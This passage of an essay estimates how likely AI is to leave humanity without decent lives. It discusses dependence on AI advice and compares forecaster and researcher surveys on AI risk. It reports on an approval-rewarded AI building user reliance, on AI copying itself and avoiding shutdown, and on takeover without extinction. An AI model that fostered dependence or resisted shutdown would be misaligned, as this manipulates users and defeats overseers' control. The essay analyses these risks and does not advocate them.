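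On the other view, a life that someone else runs isn't decent, however pleasant it feels. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives people any experience they want, and argued that most would refuse to plug in because they want to do things, not just feel as if they had. But when Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked people to imagine they were already in such a machine, roughly half chose to stay. People may value running their own lives partly because they are used to it, and those who grow up with AI might not miss that control.

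Someone can take an AI system's advice and still pass the test used here, as long as they could ignore it. Someone who couldn't get through a week without obeying the system would fail, even if they were happy.

### Could people refuse?

The main objection to this pathway is that people have often found purpose outside paid work and don't have to use AI. Retired people garden, look after grandchildren and run clubs. The Amish, who now number about 400,000 in North America, decide together which technologies to accept. About a quarter of the people in the second Character.AI survey had already stopped using the service.

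This is a strong objection, but people may find it harder to refuse the longer they use AI. The heaviest users of Character.AI were the least likely to have stopped. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models how reliance could grow even if an AI system can only give advice:

reliance next time = reliance now × (1 − fading) + encouragement × (1 − reliance now)

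"Reliance" is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, "fading" is how quickly they regain independence, and "encouragement" is how strongly each message builds reliance. If both rates stay constant, reliance settles at encouragement ÷ (encouragement + fading). With fading at 5%, reliance settles at 17% if encouragement is 1%, and at 67% if encouragement is 10%.

In Oberman's worked example, an AI system rewarded for approval gains from building users' reliance on it over 16 exchanges but not over 15. Erasing its memory often enough removes the incentive. The example is deliberately simple and leaves out people who use advice to form a better plan of their own. In the British trial, letting the AI remember earlier conversations also made little difference to most outcomes.

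Refusing to rely on AI could also come to have serious consequences. Sánchez cites a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If results like that held for real patients, a doctor who insisted on using their own judgement would harm people. Employers, insurers and courts might then penalise anyone who ignored AI advice. In private life, the consequences would usually be much milder, because nobody is harmed if a family plans its own holiday badly.

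The objection would be much weaker if children never learned to manage without AI, or if people needed an AI system's approval to get housing or medicine. It would also be weaker if everyone else preferred the company of machines, since one person can't keep up a friendship alone.

### How the estimate depends on the test

Perhaps 40% of possible futures have most people living comfortably in 2126 and leaving most of their important decisions to AI. How many of those futures count as bad depends mainly on what a decent life requires:

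| What a decent life requires | Chance that most people lack it, given comfortable dependence | Estimate on the broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Secure basic needs and a life evaluation above 4 | 1 in 50 | 0.8% (remote) |
| The same, plus being able to refuse, leave or complain | 1 in 20 | 2% (low) |
| The same, plus making most important decisions oneself | 2 in 5 | 16% (substantial) |

The estimate for this pathway is in the middle row, which uses the three tests adopted here. It is higher than the first row's because people could be content yet unable to manage without systems they have to obey. It is still low because comfortable people would have time and money to try living differently, and AI that can do their work could also teach them to do it themselves.

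The chance in the last row is much higher because people already tend to prefer AI that makes things easy and agrees with them. It is still well below 100% because many people enjoy making their own decisions, and companies could sell AI that helps them do so.

On the strict reading, the chance is remote (under 1%) in all three rows. One community that raised its own children, settled its own quarrels and used AI only when it chose to would be enough to prevent this outcome.

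## What forecasters and surveys say about these outcomes

Most published estimates of AI risk cover extinction, alone or combined with other disasters, so they don't show how survivors would live. One small study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in March 2024, addressed this directly. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people in April and May 2023 and asked them, among many other things, how likely it was that by 2100 most of humanity would be alive but people in the typical country would rate their lives below 4 out of 10.

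Half of the 22 participants were worried about AI. These 11 "concerned" participants were specialists recommended by people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. The other 11, the "sceptics", were nine superforecasters and two specialists. For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued with each other online. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

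The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20% during the project, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. These figures leave out almost every outcome in which people survive in misery, such as eight billion people living under a cruel dictatorship. Apart from extinction, the definition covered only a collapse in which world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. World output was about $100 trillion in 2022, and one participant calculated that a fall below $1 trillion would mean at least 85% of people had died.

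### Forecasts for the survivors

One participant suggested a further survey, which divided the future into outcomes that couldn't overlap. "Powerful AI" in this survey means AI that outperforms people at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The table gives each group's median, leaving out a category for anything else:

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
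| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction without anyone intending it | 3% | 0.01% |
| AI cuts the population to below half its 2023 level, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Life evaluation is below 4, mainly because people use AI to do great harm | 2% | 4% |
| Life evaluation is below 4, mainly because of AI but without human intent | 1% | 2.5% |
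| Life evaluation is between 4 and 8 | 10% | 25.5% |
| Life evaluation is above 8 | 38% | 13.5% |
| Powerful AI exists but few people use it | 4% | 20.4% |
| Nobody develops powerful AI | 12% | 10% |

The four rows on life evaluation cover only worlds where powerful AI is in use and the population is at least half its 2023 level. The row on population loss applies whether or not the survivors live well.

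The sceptics thought miserable survival was about twice as likely as the concerned participants did, although they thought AI was hundreds of times less likely to cause extinction by itself. One or two unusual answers can't explain the difference on miserable survival. At least three-quarters of the concerned group gave deliberate harm a probability below the sceptics' median of 4%. For harm without human intent, each group's median was outside the middle half of the other group's answers. With only about ten answers per group, the difference could still be due to chance.

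People who expect extinction have less probability left for other outcomes, but that explains only part of the gap. Going by the medians, the sceptics gave misery about 14% of the probability of the futures covered by the four rows on life evaluation (6.5 out of 45.5), while the concerned group gave it about 6% (3 out of 51). The concerned group thought that if AI didn't kill everyone, the typical country would probably average above 8, which no country does today. The sceptics thought an average between 4 and 8 was about twice as likely as one above 8.

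A plausible reason is that the concerned group expected AI to be running the world within decades, and such an AI could give people almost anything or kill them all. The sceptics expected humans to stay in charge for centuries, so dictators, accidents and badly run countries were still possible in the futures they expected. Some sceptics also thought AI might cause a major collapse from which humanity would recover.

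Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about the first six outcomes in the table as a group. The concerned participants' median was a 35% chance that at least one would happen before 2100, compared with 7.6% for the sceptics. Over the next thousand years, the figures were much closer, at 40% and 30%. The sceptics gave 12% for the 22nd century and 20% for the eight centuries after that, while the concerned participants gave only 3% and 1%. If the risk were spread evenly over the 22nd century, moving the deadline from 2100 to 2126 would add about three percentage points to the sceptics' figure and less than one to the concerned group's.

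The two groups probably had different disasters in mind when they gave their similar estimates of 40% and 30%. In their forecasts for the period before 2100, extinction made up most of the risk for the concerned group, while the sceptics' risk was mostly of people surviving in misery.

### What these forecasts can't settle

Adding up medians can be misleading. The sceptics' medians for the six bad outcomes add up to 7.6%, which matches their answer for all six combined. The concerned participants' medians add up to only 23.5%, but their combined answer was 35%. For example, suppose one forecaster gives a 9% chance of a dictatorship and no chance of an accident, another gives the reverse, and a third rules out both. The median is zero for each disaster but 9% for the two together. So the concerned group's 2% and 1% for miserable survival don't necessarily mean 3% overall, and the percentages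 calculated above from such sums are rough.

The measure of misery also has a serious flaw, because it counts every country equally, whatever its population. It uses the average life evaluation in the median country, which was Bolivia, at 5.68, when the forecasters answered. For that figure to fall below 4, more than half of all countries would have to average below 4. If life became wretched in the seven largest countries, where about half of humanity lives, the median would move by only a few places. Low scores in dozens of small countries could also bring the median below 4 while most people lived well elsewhere.

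The forecasts therefore apply only to the broad reading, and only loosely. Even if every country averaged below 4, some people in each would probably still have good lives, so the strict reading would not be met. The survey also didn't specify how long the misery had to last or include a test for whether people had secure food or any say over how they lived.

Rosenberg and colleagues chose the participants because they disagreed, so the sample is not typical of any larger population and averaging the two groups would be meaningless. Final estimates of existential catastrophe also varied within each group, from 2.4% to 55% among the concerned and from 0.0001% to 2% among the sceptics. Superforecasters have earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody has a record of forecasting 77 years ahead.

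The forecasts are also old, as the project began only weeks after GPT-4 came out. The participants thought it would particularly help to narrow their disagreement if they knew whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI could plan how to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of such a finding was 25%, and the sceptics' was 1%. Two sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe to 5%, one from 0.5% and the other from 0.02%. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is only a step towards such a finding.

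We can't tell how the events of 2026 would have changed the forecasts of miserable survival. Those forecasts can rise while forecasts of extinction fall. For example, one concerned participant lowered their estimate of existential catastrophe from 65% to 55%, partly because they had come to think AI might take over without killing everyone soon afterwards. They tentatively put a 10% chance on a takeover without extinction.

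Despite these limits, the study is a useful check on the estimates for individual pathways. The 6% estimate for rule by a small group is higher than either group's figure for deliberate harm, and the 7% for neglect by institutions is well above both figures for harm without intent. Part of the difference comes from the definitions. People can lack secure food or any control over their lives in a country that averages 5, and a typical country would fall below 4 only after several severe losses at once. The forecasts also stop in 2100, when slow neglect might have only begun to cause widespread deprivation. But nine of the sceptics have good forecasting records, so the gap is also some reason to think the pathway estimates are too high.

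### A survey of AI researchers

The most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In September 2026 it published *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, based on answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences in 2023. About 10% responded.

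In 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. In the 2023 survey, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The 2024 answers varied widely. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more.

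We can't tell from the answers how likely the researchers thought it was that people would survive but live in misery. Suppose one researcher sees a 9% chance of extinction and a 1% chance that people survive but AI enslaves them, while another sees a 1% chance of extinction and a 9% chance that people live comfortably under machines they can't control. Both would answer 10%, although neither sees more than a 1% chance of miserable survival.

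The question may also leave out most of the ways people's lives could become miserable. If a dictator used AI to terrorise everyone else, the human species would arguably still be in power, because the dictator is human. If wages collapsed and governments let people go hungry, landowners and officials might still control events. A researcher who thought either outcome was likely could reasonably answer 0%. The 10% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the chance of a world without decent lives. AI Impacts could learn more by asking researchers to divide their answer between extinction, survival in misery, and a comfortable life without power.

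In a more relevant part of the survey, AI Impacts asked researchers how concerned they were about various developments over the next 30 years. Between 69% and 72% were substantially or extremely concerned about each of three dangers: dangerous groups getting tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian governments using AI to control their people, and growing inequality. Only 46% were as concerned about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Like the sceptics in 2023, many researchers seem to worry more about what people will do with AI than about what AI will do by itself. But they may have had moderate harms in mind, such as somewhat wider pay gaps, and they may be concerned about outcomes they think unlikely.

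It's also unclear whose views the survey represents. AI Impacts thinks it probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond than others, or less likely. In a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also describes, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. This is consistent with the 10%, since someone can take a risk seriously without it being their main concern. AI researchers also have no special knowledge of whether a government would feed people whose labour had become worthless, which is a question about politics and economics.

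Two other surveys asked almost the same question. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, attendees' median answer was between 40% and 60%, but people who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the median answer from 241 AI models was 10%, which matches the researchers' figure. This isn't independent confirmation, because the models probably repeat published surveys and other text from their training data.

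### Warnings from people who build AI

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), gives no probability. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, the head of one of Anthropic's safety research teams responded that there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade.

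Palisade Research, a nonprofit, then released interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits they aren't representative.

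These are all estimates of extinction, so even the high ones give no reason to raise the estimates for the seven pathways. If Irving is right, all the futures in which humans survive, including the good ones, have a combined probability of one half.

Paul Christiano's warning is more relevant. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The headline is about extinction, but Christiano has said before that a takeover might well leave billions of people alive. He didn't say how likely he thought loss of control was, or how survivors would live.

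One reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the 2023 study broadly shared the concerned group's estimates but found the study's focus on extinction confusing. This reader thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as "extremely bad outcomes" from AI. That phrase could include futures in which people lose power but still live comfortably, so we can't tell from this estimate how people would live.

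### Figures that measure different things

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk from AI and judged that 18 of them each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. But according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina caused losses that large in 2005, and nearly everyone outside the affected region went on living as before.

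The panel's estimates of which risks would be hardest to reduce are more useful. When the experts assumed that people took cost-effective precautions, only five risks stayed above 10%. These included the centralisation of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm, all of which resemble pathways to a world without decent lives. But the threshold for catastrophe was far too low for us to infer how likely such a world is.

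The main estimates differ in what they count:

| Estimate | Figure | Deadline | Does it count comfortable people who have lost control to AI? | Does it count a world made miserable by a dictator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenberg and colleagues, existential catastrophe | 20% (concerned), 0.12% (sceptics) | 2100 | No | No |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, any of six bad outcomes | 35% (concerned), 7.6% (sceptics) | 2100 | No | Yes |
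| AI Impacts, median researcher | 10% | None | Probably | Depends on the respondent |
| Panel of 272 experts | Over 10% for each of 18 risks | 2030 | Possibly, as damage to democracy | Yes |
| Irving and Nanda, extinction | About 50%, and at least 10% | None reported | No | No |

Other recent surveys also measure something other than the chance that no decent human lives will remain. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the chance that AI would cause a disaster killing at least 10% of humanity, but this question doesn't cover how the survivors would live. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. That is an opinion about policy, which people could hold because they feared extinction,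 unemployment or a dictatorship.

Even two surveys that asked about the same outcome might not be comparable. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes an earlier survey in which people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. When they answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Professional forecasters are more used to small probabilities, but few have had to decide whether the risk of a global dictatorship is 4% or 0.4%.

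Forecasts also depend on what forecasters expect others to do about the danger. One of Hanania's readers points out that some optimists probably assume governments will ban or restrict the most dangerous AI. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two groups disagreed partly about how well society would respond. A forecaster who gives a low chance of misery because they expect strong laws against AI-enabled coups would presumably give a higher one if legislators used that forecast as a reason not to pass the laws.
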